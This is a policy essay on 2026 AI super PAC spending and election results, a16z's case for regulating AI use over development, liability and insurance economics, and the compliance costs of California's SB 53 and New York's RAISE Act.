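Leading the Future's election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the wider movement, because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, dismissed this as the kind of spin people need only when they don't succeed.

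### The general election

Both networks had good records in the other primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, two had yet to face a vote, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

The networks then became much more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores, but Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

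The network backed the losing candidate in three competitive races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists them as Darline Graham, who was running for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, all Republicans. Graham's defeat was by far the most expensive. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Press reports put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, White counted nearly $4.1 million including the primary runoff, and FEC records available a few days after the election showed $3.2 million.

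The network spent small sums on the other two, about $590,000 on Flint and $509,000 on Buckhout. The Buckhout money went on her primary, which she won, so it is a stretch to say that the network's money failed in her general election. If help in a primary counts, Jay Feely also belongs on the list, because the network announced $600,000 for his Arizona primary and he lost in November. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive race it entered, but Jared Moskowitz, one of the Democrats it backed, won a Florida seat that she does not class as safe. With so few races, a different definition of "competitive" noticeably changes the network's record.

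The Democrats Public First backed did well, but its Republicans mostly lost. Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican in Colorado, Brian Poindexter won in Ohio, and Bob Brooks won in Pennsylvania. Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco after the network spent about $3.5 million supporting him. He will be able to introduce federal bills from January.

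### Why do the totals differ?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, tracks spending by AI-focused super PACs and sorts the PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" groups. The writer Molly White runs another tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which also covers cryptocurrency.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Transformer, as of November 6 | Independent spending that AI-focused super PACs reported to the FEC: $27.9 million "pro-innovation", $44.4 million "pro-safety" |
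| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, about $170 million of it from cryptocurrency |

The two AI totals are fairly close, and may differ because the trackers include different groups or had different filings. Most of the $250 million was cryptocurrency industry spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side AI and crypto groups supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, at a cost of $74.7 million. Most of that was also cryptocurrency money, with more than $64 million spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

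The three figures cover only independent spending, which means advertising and other campaigning for or against a candidate. They leave out the networks' overheads, unspent money, and policy campaigns by nonprofits. They therefore exclude Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action and policy advertising by Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to Leading the Future.

According to Transformer's breakdown, supporters of stricter rules spent about $1.60 on these elections for every dollar spent by the investors' side. Without the Bores race, the two sides' spending would have been much closer.

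### How much did the money matter?

The simplest explanation for the November results is that Democrats had a very good year. They gained more than 40 House seats. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country also voted just over four points further towards them than public information had suggested. A network that chose its races from the polls would have overestimated its Republicans' chances.

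The results fit that explanation closely. Gage names 13 candidates whom one of the two networks supported in notable races. One is Wiener, who ran for a seat that no Republican was likely to win. Among the other 12, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent. Someone who knew only each candidate's party could have predicted 11 of those 12 results, and also knowing which AI network supported the candidate would have helped very little.

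Anger about data centres probably hurt the investors' candidates as well. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a survey reported in June, however, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues by importance. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but people are also more likely to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. Voters who object to a data centre's water use may also have no view on whether developers should publish safety frameworks.

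Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the industry's money a liability by opposing candidates they considered too close to the industry. They claimed 11 victories out of 11, but both opposed the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so the 11 victories were over ten people. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had endorsed. A Democratic wave could explain every defeat except his, and many things could have decided that one race.

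The win rates can't show whether the spending worked. If Leading the Future's $4.8 million moved the South Carolina vote by a point, Graham would still have lost, and the results would look the same. The group's long list of safe winners isn't evidence of success either, since those candidates were expected to win without its money.

### Did it frighten other legislators?

Deterrence was always the more ambitious aim, and it may not show up in election results, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no trace. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's involvement will become a target.

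Some evidence suggests that the warning had an effect. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, and a month later Hochul insisted on a weaker RAISE Act. But she had other reasons for weakening it, including the chance to match California's law. In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies. The Democrats' advertisements attacking data centres are partial evidence against that claim, although such attacks are easier than writing legal duties for frontier developers.

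There is stronger evidence that the warning lost its effect. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, campaigned openly against the super PACs and won his race for the state senate. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed duties for frontier developers. In 2025 a legislator sponsoring such a bill might have feared facing an $8 million attack without help, but after June, legislators knew from the Bores race that an attack might bring in more than twice as much money in support, though Bores still lost.

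After the election, each network gave an account that suited it. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might", although most of the Republicans his own network supported lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It had more than $20 million left, enough to start paying for that plan. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

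Altman may have judged too early, because the donors also wanted influence over what Congress does next. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, as saying the spending "will certainly have an effect" on how members vote. His prediction can't be checked yet, because none of the federal frontier proposals has reached a final vote.

When those votes come, comparing how each network's candidates vote will be misleading, because each network chose people who already leaned its way. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would preempt some state laws. Public First's network spent about $1 million on Celeste Maloy, who helped outline the SAFE AI Act, which would not preempt them. Obernolte was working on federal AI policy before either network existed. A better test would be whether members whom a network helped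 or threatened change their positions afterward more than similar members it left alone.

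## Should the law govern how AI is used rather than how it is built?

Election results don't settle whether a16z is right about what the law should contain. Its central argument has hardly changed since January 2025, when Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, urged legislators to regulate how people use AI and not how developers build it. In 2026 he still called this the "cornerstone" of a16z's approach. Pieced together from what he and his colleagues have written and said, the argument runs:

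1. Governments have traditionally regulated technology by how people use it, not by how engineers make it.
2. Existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI.
3. Rules on development don't stop wrongdoers, because wrongdoers ignore rules.
4. Legislators should add new rules only where they have evidence of marginal risk.
5. The law should therefore punish harmful use and leave development alone.

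a16z doesn't hold the conclusion in its strictest form. Perault accepts that Congress may pass laws on how models are designed and how they perform, and the firm has proposed a few duties for developers itself. But it uses the argument against most of what the frontier AI bills require.

### Hammers, aircraft and drugs

Perault compares AI with hammers, which have no manufacturing law of their own, and with the internet. He writes that the protocols that carry web pages and email "were not saddled with regulatory obligations". He is broadly right about software, since programmers in the United States have been free to write almost anything, and the law has dealt with the harm afterwards.

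Some computing laws do govern how systems are built. Casado of a16z praised one of them, the extension of "lawful intercept" to computer systems, as a policy that worked. Lawful intercept rules require phone and broadband companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them.

Rules on how a product is built are common outside computing. A company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides who may build and run a reactor. Cars are regulated more lightly, as carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards, though regulators can order a recall. All these industries also have rules on use. For example, pilots need licences, and drunk drivers can go to prison.

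A hammer blow usually injures one person, and whoever swings the hammer is nearly always to blame, but a badly designed airliner can kill hundreds of people when the crew has done nothing wrong. The passengers can't inspect the plane, and the manufacturer can fix the design far more cheaply than anyone else can avoid the crash. Even a hammer's maker has to pay if a defect makes the head fly off and hurt someone.

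Most uses of AI are better compared to a hammer. Someone who writes a fake invoice with a chatbot has committed ordinary fraud with a new tool. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that might act against its users' wishes, is more like an airliner, and SB 53 covers only dangers of that kind. The airliner comparison doesn't show that AI needs an equivalent of drug approval, though. SB 53's duties are lighter than those on carmakers, because it sets no technical standard and creates no power of recall.

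### When punishment afterwards is not enough

The claim that existing law covers most harmful uses of AI is true of fraud, discrimination and deceptive selling. a16z also admits that laws aren't enough without enforcement. Perault spent a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where he saw how much work it takes to build a case. The firm wants enforcement agencies to have more money, staff and technical training, and wants the Justice Department to look for gaps in the law.

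Whether the threat of punishment or a lawsuit will make people careful is a separate question. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell's economic analysis from the 1980s, compares lawsuits after an accident with rules made beforehand. In his analysis, the choice between them depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents and that some health and environmental hazards call for direct regulation.

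Liability law could fail to deter catastrophes involving AI or compensate their victims. The user may be a hacker in a country that won't extradite him, or may expect to die in the attack. Victims could sue the developer instead, but courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime.

The victims may also be unable to prove which model supplied the crucial step. Suppose an attacker got useful help from three companies' models, each equally likely to have supplied it. Civil courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Each company has a one-in-three chance of being the cause, so none of them pays, and a company that foresees this has less reason to be careful. Courts could instead divide the damages according to probability, as some have done in other fields.

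Sometimes the user may have done nothing wrong. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. If the user asked for something innocent and the developer didn't expect the result, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

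Some harm is also too large for any remedy. Nathan Labenz pressed Perault on this in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 podcast interview. a16z had recently bought the network the show belongs to, though Labenz said no topic was off limits. Labenz argued that if the COVID pandemic began with a laboratory accident, fining the laboratory afterwards would be almost pointless. Perault replied that society had not responded to COVID by making research harder for every biologist, because the same research may help stop the next pandemic.

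Perault said he didn't know the law on biological research, and it is stricter than he assumed. American laboratories must register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. The law places advance controls only on the few biologists whose work could cause a disaster. Supporters of SB 53 want a similar approach for AI, with much weaker controls.

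### A harm larger than the company

The best-studied weakness of liability is that nobody can pay more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose the same $30,000 whether the accident caused $30,000 of harm or $100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Extra safeguards would cost $50 million and reduce the chance to 0.2%. The expected damage to the public would fall by $160 million, from $200 million to $40 million.

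But the company can't lose more than its $1 billion. The safeguards reduce its own expected payout from $10 million to $2 million, a saving of $8 million. If it cares only about money, it will release the model without them, even if every victim is certain to win in court. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the company had at least $6.25 billion in assets.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. The safeguards would then save the company the whole $10 million, so a company with $5 billion would have reason to buy them. This is why Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence. But a negligence rule works only if a court can later determine what proper care would have been, which is easier when the developer had to write down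 its safety practices in advance.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined which AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout used figures from mid-2025 or earlier and warned that the startups' finances were volatile.

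SB 53 fits this analysis badly because liability works worst on companies with few assets, yet the law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Supporters can defend that choice by arguing that the richest developers usually build the most capable models, or that small companies can't afford the paperwork, but not by arguing that large developers couldn't pay for ordinary accidents.

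Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, worried about the race for market share and about rivals sharing the benefit of safety research that one company pays for. Both can make even a rich company less careful than it should be. He worried less about limited assets, which he didn't expect to be the industry's main problem.

Insurers might in principle do some of a regulator's work by charging careless developers more. But Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. This would let insurers set many of the safety conditions, but the requirement would still be a rule about development, because companies would have to buy the cover before any harm occurred.

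Trout's earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying nuclear power's liability system to the worst AI accidents. The developer alone would pay, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed limit. Trout argues that the limit would change little, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. For nuclear power, however, legislators required a licence as well and didn't rely on liability alone.

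### Do wrongdoers make development rules useless?

*What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an a16z discussion between Perault and investing partner Guido Appenzeller, says that "bad guys don't tend to follow rules". That is true, but SB 53 applies to developers, who mostly do follow rules. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors, a rule that works without hijackers having to obey it.

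The objection is much stronger where a criminal can get an equally capable model elsewhere, for instance by downloading a foreign one, because a safeguard on an American model then achieves little. The safeguard may still help if the American model is well ahead of the alternatives, and the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the leading models.

Perault has a better argument against SB 53 in particular. He told Labenz that publishing a safety plan doesn't stop accidents, and that such plans might prevent very few. Labenz agreed that they were a weak barrier, and said their main purpose was to avoid "flying blind". If plans prevent little, a legislator could reasonably either drop the requirement to save the expense or add audits and minimum standards to make it more effective.

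### Marginal to what?

Marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline, and it is hard to say what that baseline should be. This complicates a16z's demand for evidence of marginal risk, which otherwise sounds reasonable because nobody in this debate wants rules against imaginary dangers.

Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. His definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any risk that AI adds. If AI made an existing crime ten times as common, the marginal risk would be very large by the usual definition, but it might not count as a new class of risk.

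SB 53 has its own test of marginal risk, which disregards danger from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can defend itself by pointing to a library book but not to a rival's chatbot. If each developer could point to the others, they could all offer the same dangerous help and none would have to count it as a risk. The rule may still seem unfair, because a model that repeats what a free one already says adds little danger by itself.

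Casado wrote in December 2024 that the discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. He noted that people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models had since done little damage. It was fair to hold people accountable for those predictions, but the harmlessness of a weak model is little evidence that a much more capable one will be harmless. A record without disasters is also poor evidence of safety when the disasters in question are rare. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one.

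Testing what models can do can produce better evidence, and developers hold much of it. SB 53's risk summaries and incident reports would therefore help supply the evidence Casado said was missing. His standard makes sense for a ban on releasing models, which could cost a great deal, but less sense as an objection to collecting the evidence.

### What legislators can't know in advance

The best argument for a16z's position is that legislators don't know enough to write good rules. In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault, Casado and Ramaswamy contend that rules on AI development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete.

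Those who want the law to govern how AI is used have some academic support. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules made in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, and that scholars have neglected what should happen after harm occurs. But the paper also finds existing liability law inadequate for AI, whether or not it requires proof of fault, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on existing law.

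Email shows both the potential benefit and the risk of regulating how a technology is built. Its basic protocol originally let a sender put any name on a message, and fraudsters exploited this for decades. A rule requiring proof of the sender's identity might have prevented a lot of crime. But hardly any legislator in the early 1980s would have known to ask for one, and a badly chosen rule might have kept email from spreading.

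Compute thresholds are the clearest case of a rule that becomes outdated as technology improves. Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb". He notes that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, performs about four quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1,000 times as many as a chip from ten years earlier. One H100 running at full speed would need about 800 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If chips improve by another factor of 1,000, a single chip will reach it in less than ten months, and a well-equipped hobbyist could qualify as a frontier developer under the law.

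SB 53 limits the damage in two ways. The yearly review of its definitions could lead to a recommendation for a higher threshold, although only the legislature could adopt one. The hobbyist would also escape the heavier duties, because those depend on revenue, which a16z itself considers a better test than compute. Appenzeller also asks whose computation counts when a startup builds on someone else's open model. The statute's definition of a developer largely resolves this question, because it covers only a company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold.

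SB 53 also carries less risk of locking the wrong practice into law than a detailed technical code would, because large developers write their own frameworks and can update them. They can therefore make weak promises, but if the legislature wrote stricter ones into the law, it would have to revise them as the technology changed.

Lawmakers can regulate both how AI is used and how it is built. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, assumes that regulators are imperfectly informed and that some wrongdoers escape suit or can't pay. In his model, neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using both is generally better than using one. This result is about accidents in general, and a bad enough rule could still do more harm than good. But it shows a gap in a16z's argument, because existing law can punish misuse while another law makes developers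 take precautions. SB 53 expressly leaves people's other legal duties and remedies in place.

### The roadmap of December 2025

a16z turned its argument into a legislative programme on December 17, 2025, six days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reported it that week. The roadmap has nine parts. Four are about spending and public services: training workers, building infrastructure, funding research, and using AI in government. The others cover harmful use, children, cyber and national security risks, transparency, and the division of power between Congress and the states.

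a16z's proposals on children go well beyond punishing misuse. They would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent and give parents of teenagers controls over settings and hours of use. Companies would also have to write protocols for what their products do when a user talks about suicide. These duties apply before any child comes to harm, and the last resembles SB 53's safety framework, since in both the company writes down how it will handle a foreseeable danger. a16z could answer that these duties fall on companies offering a service to the public, not on the people who build models. Still, it has accepted that the law should require precautions against some harms before they happen.

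Its transparency proposal, "AI model facts", is modelled on nutrition labels. It would apply to the more powerful base models, which other developers build on.

| Information | a16z's model facts | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, release date, languages, intended uses, terms of use | Yes | Yes, in similar terms |
| Period the training data covers | Yes | No |
| A way for people to contact the developer | No | Yes |
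| How the developer decides that a model is dangerous, and what it does then | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Results of catastrophic risk assessments, and the role of outside evaluators | No | Summaries, for large developers |
| How the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Risks from models the company uses internally | No | Summaries sent confidentially to the state, for large developers |
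| Critical safety incidents | No | Reported to the state |

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. a16z would leave such statements to consumer protection law.

The two lists differ because they serve different people. a16z asks what would help a customer choose a model, and the date when the training data ends is useful for that. But the victims of a biological attack may not be customers of any AI company. Trout argues more generally that market pressure helps keep products safe for buyers but does much less to protect other people. A better label therefore wouldn't fill the gap that SB 53 is meant to fill.

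a16z was already promoting the idea in April 2025, according to Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). An early version, set out by Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggested including scores on standard benchmarks. The roadmap's list leaves them out, and they were the only item that measured how capable a model was. When Labenz asked whether leading developers should have to reveal what the models inside their laboratories can do, Perault offered the fact sheet in reply. It wouldn't have told Labenz what he wanted to know.

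Perault also has a constitutional reason for keeping the list short. Under the First Amendment, the government can most easily make a business disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California, one over a law that required companies to assess how their online services might harm children, and the other over a law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. Perault expects laws that make companies speculate about AI's future dangers to fail for the same reasons.

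The risk to SB 53 is real, because a summary of a catastrophic risk assessment contains judgments as well as facts. But the law requires a company to report its own tests and procedures and lets it reach its own conclusions. Lawfare reports that the same appeals court is considering a challenge by xAI, an a16z holding, to California's law on disclosing training data. The court's ruling may affect how judges treat other AI transparency laws.

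### Does AI help attackers and defenders equally?

In its roadmap's discussion of cyberattacks, a16z claims that "AI does not create net-new incremental risk" because, unlike technologies that favour one side, it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. In the same paragraph, a16z warns that AI lets people with minimal technical skill mount sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and that more governments and criminals could do so in future. A water company that no capable attacker had previously targeted therefore faces a new risk unless its defences improve just as fast.

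AI that helps attackers and defenders equally can still leave some organisations less safe. Suppose both groups use it to find the same flaw on the same day, in software that 1,000 organisations run. If 900 install a fix at once and 100 take a month, those 100 are exposed for that month to attackers who might never have found the flaw without AI. Over a longer period, the balance could shift towards defenders, because software companies can use the same tools to remove flaws before releasing a product. A large technology company might end up safer than before and a small hospital less safe. The roadmap gives no figures to show that such gains and losses cancel out.

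The claim is even weaker for biological weapons, which a16z discusses separately. AI might help one person make a pathogen and another design a vaccine, but the pathogen could spread for months before anyone could make enough doses.

a16z's practical advice on cybersecurity doesn't depend on the claim. It wants AI companies to be able to share information about misuse without breaking antitrust law, and banks to be able to adopt AI defences more easily. It also warns against restricting defenders' access to AI, which SB 53 doesn't do.

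The federal testing office that a16z proposes could help measure the balance between attack and defence if it could examine the strongest models before release. The roadmap doesn't say whether developers would have to give it that access.

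## Do safety rules burden startups, protect large companies or help China?

a16z also makes an economic case against rules on AI development. It argues that startups can't afford to comply with them, that large companies use them to shut out competitors, and that they help China by slowing American developers down.

### What does compliance cost, and who pays?

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for small and large companies. Suppose the paperwork a law requires costs $500,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company earning $5 million and 0.01% for a company earning $5 billion. The small company might have to give up two engineers to pay for it. Perault made this argument on a podcast, the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025).

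The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if a small company has to comply, and hardly any have to under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

| Hypothetical company | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| App startup using someone else's model, $5 million revenue | None | None |
| Startup training its own model with 10^25 operations, $5 million revenue | None | None |
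| Startup training above 10^26 operations, $5 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports, honest statements about risk, whistleblower protection | Transparency and incident reports, honest statements about risk |
| Developer training above 10^26 operations, $5 billion revenue | All of these, plus a safety framework and risk summaries | The same as in California, without the whistleblower rules; also a disclosure statement and a share of the state office's costs |

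According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither law is meant to apply to small developers, and few startups could train a model above the laws' compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers worldwide that appeared to have passed 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. More have done so since, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that a frontier training programme now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A startup that can raise that much can also afford legal advice on complying with the laws.

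Published estimates of what frontier rules cost are all rough. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), who opposed the RAISE Act, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work of complying. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. That version of the bill required regular outside audits, which the final law doesn't. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate is $562,000, or about 0.11% of revenue for a company that just qualifies as a large developer. If the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be only about 1.1% of revenue.

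The government's estimates of compliance time may be too low. The Biden administration proposed making frontier developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter, and officials expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that three industry groups called this a significant underestimate. He also asked three chatbots. Claude estimated 1,140 hours per company, well above the 333 implied by the official figures, but Grok estimated 380 and ChatGPT 280. This is weak evidence for his conclusion that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. The 333-hour figure is also uncertain because it assumes that 15 companies would report. If only five did, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

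The Future Society, which favoured binding rules, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) what a strict draft of the European law would cost developers of general-purpose models. Its figures for a model trained with 10^26 operations add up to about €1.4 million for internal testing, outside evaluation and documentation, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. That percentage understates the relative cost, because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse. For a training run costing €100 million, the same €1.4 million would be 1.4%.

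Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could add up to €400,000 for some types of system. But the Act covers many products that cost far less to build than a frontier model. A €400,000 compliance cost would add 40% to the cost of a €1 million product and 0.4% to that of a €100 million model.

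Gounardes and Bores (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors, pointed out in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This suggests that large companies can tolerate such duties, but it provides no evidence about small ones.

### What happened to startups after the GDPR?

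The best evidence that technology rules can hurt startups comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in Europe and elsewhere before and after that date. It found 26.1% fewer monthly deals for EU ventures, relative to American ones, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

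MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* quotes the economists as saying that some of the money may have moved to American ventures. If so, comparing Europe with the United States exaggerates Europe's loss. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America. Europe would then have 90 and America 110, an 18% fall relative to America, although Europe lost only 10% of its deals and the total didn't change. The economists' data also ended less than a year after the law took effect.

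A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compared data-heavy industries with other industries in both Europe and the United States. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds, so European startups may have lost experienced backers as well as money. Jin and Wagman worked on both studies, and they cover almost the same period, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. Perault, who cites Wagman's work, told the Technology Policy Institute that there had been relatively little research on the effects of such a big law.

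Still, the findings are a serious warning about broad rules. The GDPR applies to businesses of almost any size that handle personal data in Europe, and its fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The closest American equivalents are privacy rules and laws on automated decisions. In an official analysis described by Rinehart, California estimated that one such set of rules would affect 13,082 to 52,326 businesses. Startups have a much stronger case against such rules than against SB 53, which applies to a small number of very well-funded companies.

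### How could the rules reach startups indirectly?

A startup may grow until the heavier duties apply to it, and investors consider that from the start. But by then it earns more than $500 million a year, and on the estimates above, compliance would cost far too little to justify staying small. Both laws also count the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory that a large company controls could owe the full set of duties while earning almost nothing itself, though its parent could presumably help.

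Safety rules might also burden startups indirectly, through the developers whose AI models they use. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends $5 million a year on compliance and passes all of it on to customers, its prices rise by 0.1%, and a startup that spends $200,000 a year on its models pays $200 more. Contract terms could be a bigger nuisance. A developer that must report incidents may want more information about what its customers are doing, and a small customer can't easily refuse. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) included businesses that use AI for underwriting, credit decisions and fraud prevention in its discussion of SB 53, although the law is aimed mainly at large developers.

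Legislators could also lower the thresholds, and a16z may turn out to be right about future legislatures. So far, though, the three states that have passed frontier laws have added duties and left small companies alone. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that New York adopted California's revenue test and that Illinois kept the same $500 million figure when it added yearly audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, also recommended matching regulatory burdens to companies' resources.

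### Do large developers want rules that keep rivals out?

For four decades, a new airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to compete on America's main routes. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the board never approved a new major airline. Existing airlines had to influence only one agency to keep every newcomer out. Andreessen and Horowitz fear the same in AI, and describe successful companies pulling "the rope ladder up behind them".

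a16z applies the word "licensing" to more than formal licences. Perault includes a rule that a model must reach a minimum score on a government benchmark before release, because a few large companies would come to shape the benchmark. He has similar doubts about a voluntary certificate that protects its holder from lawsuits. If startups can't afford the certificate, they have to compete with companies that enjoy a legal protection they lack. He would accept a range of benchmarks that startups could use at reasonable cost. These are good arguments, but they don't apply to SB 53, which gives nobody the power to refuse a newcomer.

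The developers' own lobbying gives mixed support to the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI has changed its position most often. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate panel in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, supported the moratorium on state laws, and in 2026 endorsed Illinois's SB 315. In September 2026 it called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic got SB 1047 weakened before giving it lukewarm support, then endorsed SB 53 and SB 315.

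Most large technology companies fought the Illinois bill, which is evidence against the claim that frontier laws protect them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists three trade groups that opposed it, including the Chamber of Progress. That group's partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and a16z, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted audits that will apply to them and not to startups. They may have wanted to settle on mild rules before anyone wrote harsher ones, since CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard.

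The charge is more convincing when it concerns cheap open models from China, which compete directly with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. In July 2026 Dean Ball, by then a policy leader at OpenAI, wrote that he expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on anyone using them. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, wondered whether he was predicting this or hoping for it. Foundation Capital, a venture firm that admits "everyone in this fight is self-interested," says in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that OpenAI has reportedly lobbied alongside Anthropic against these models.

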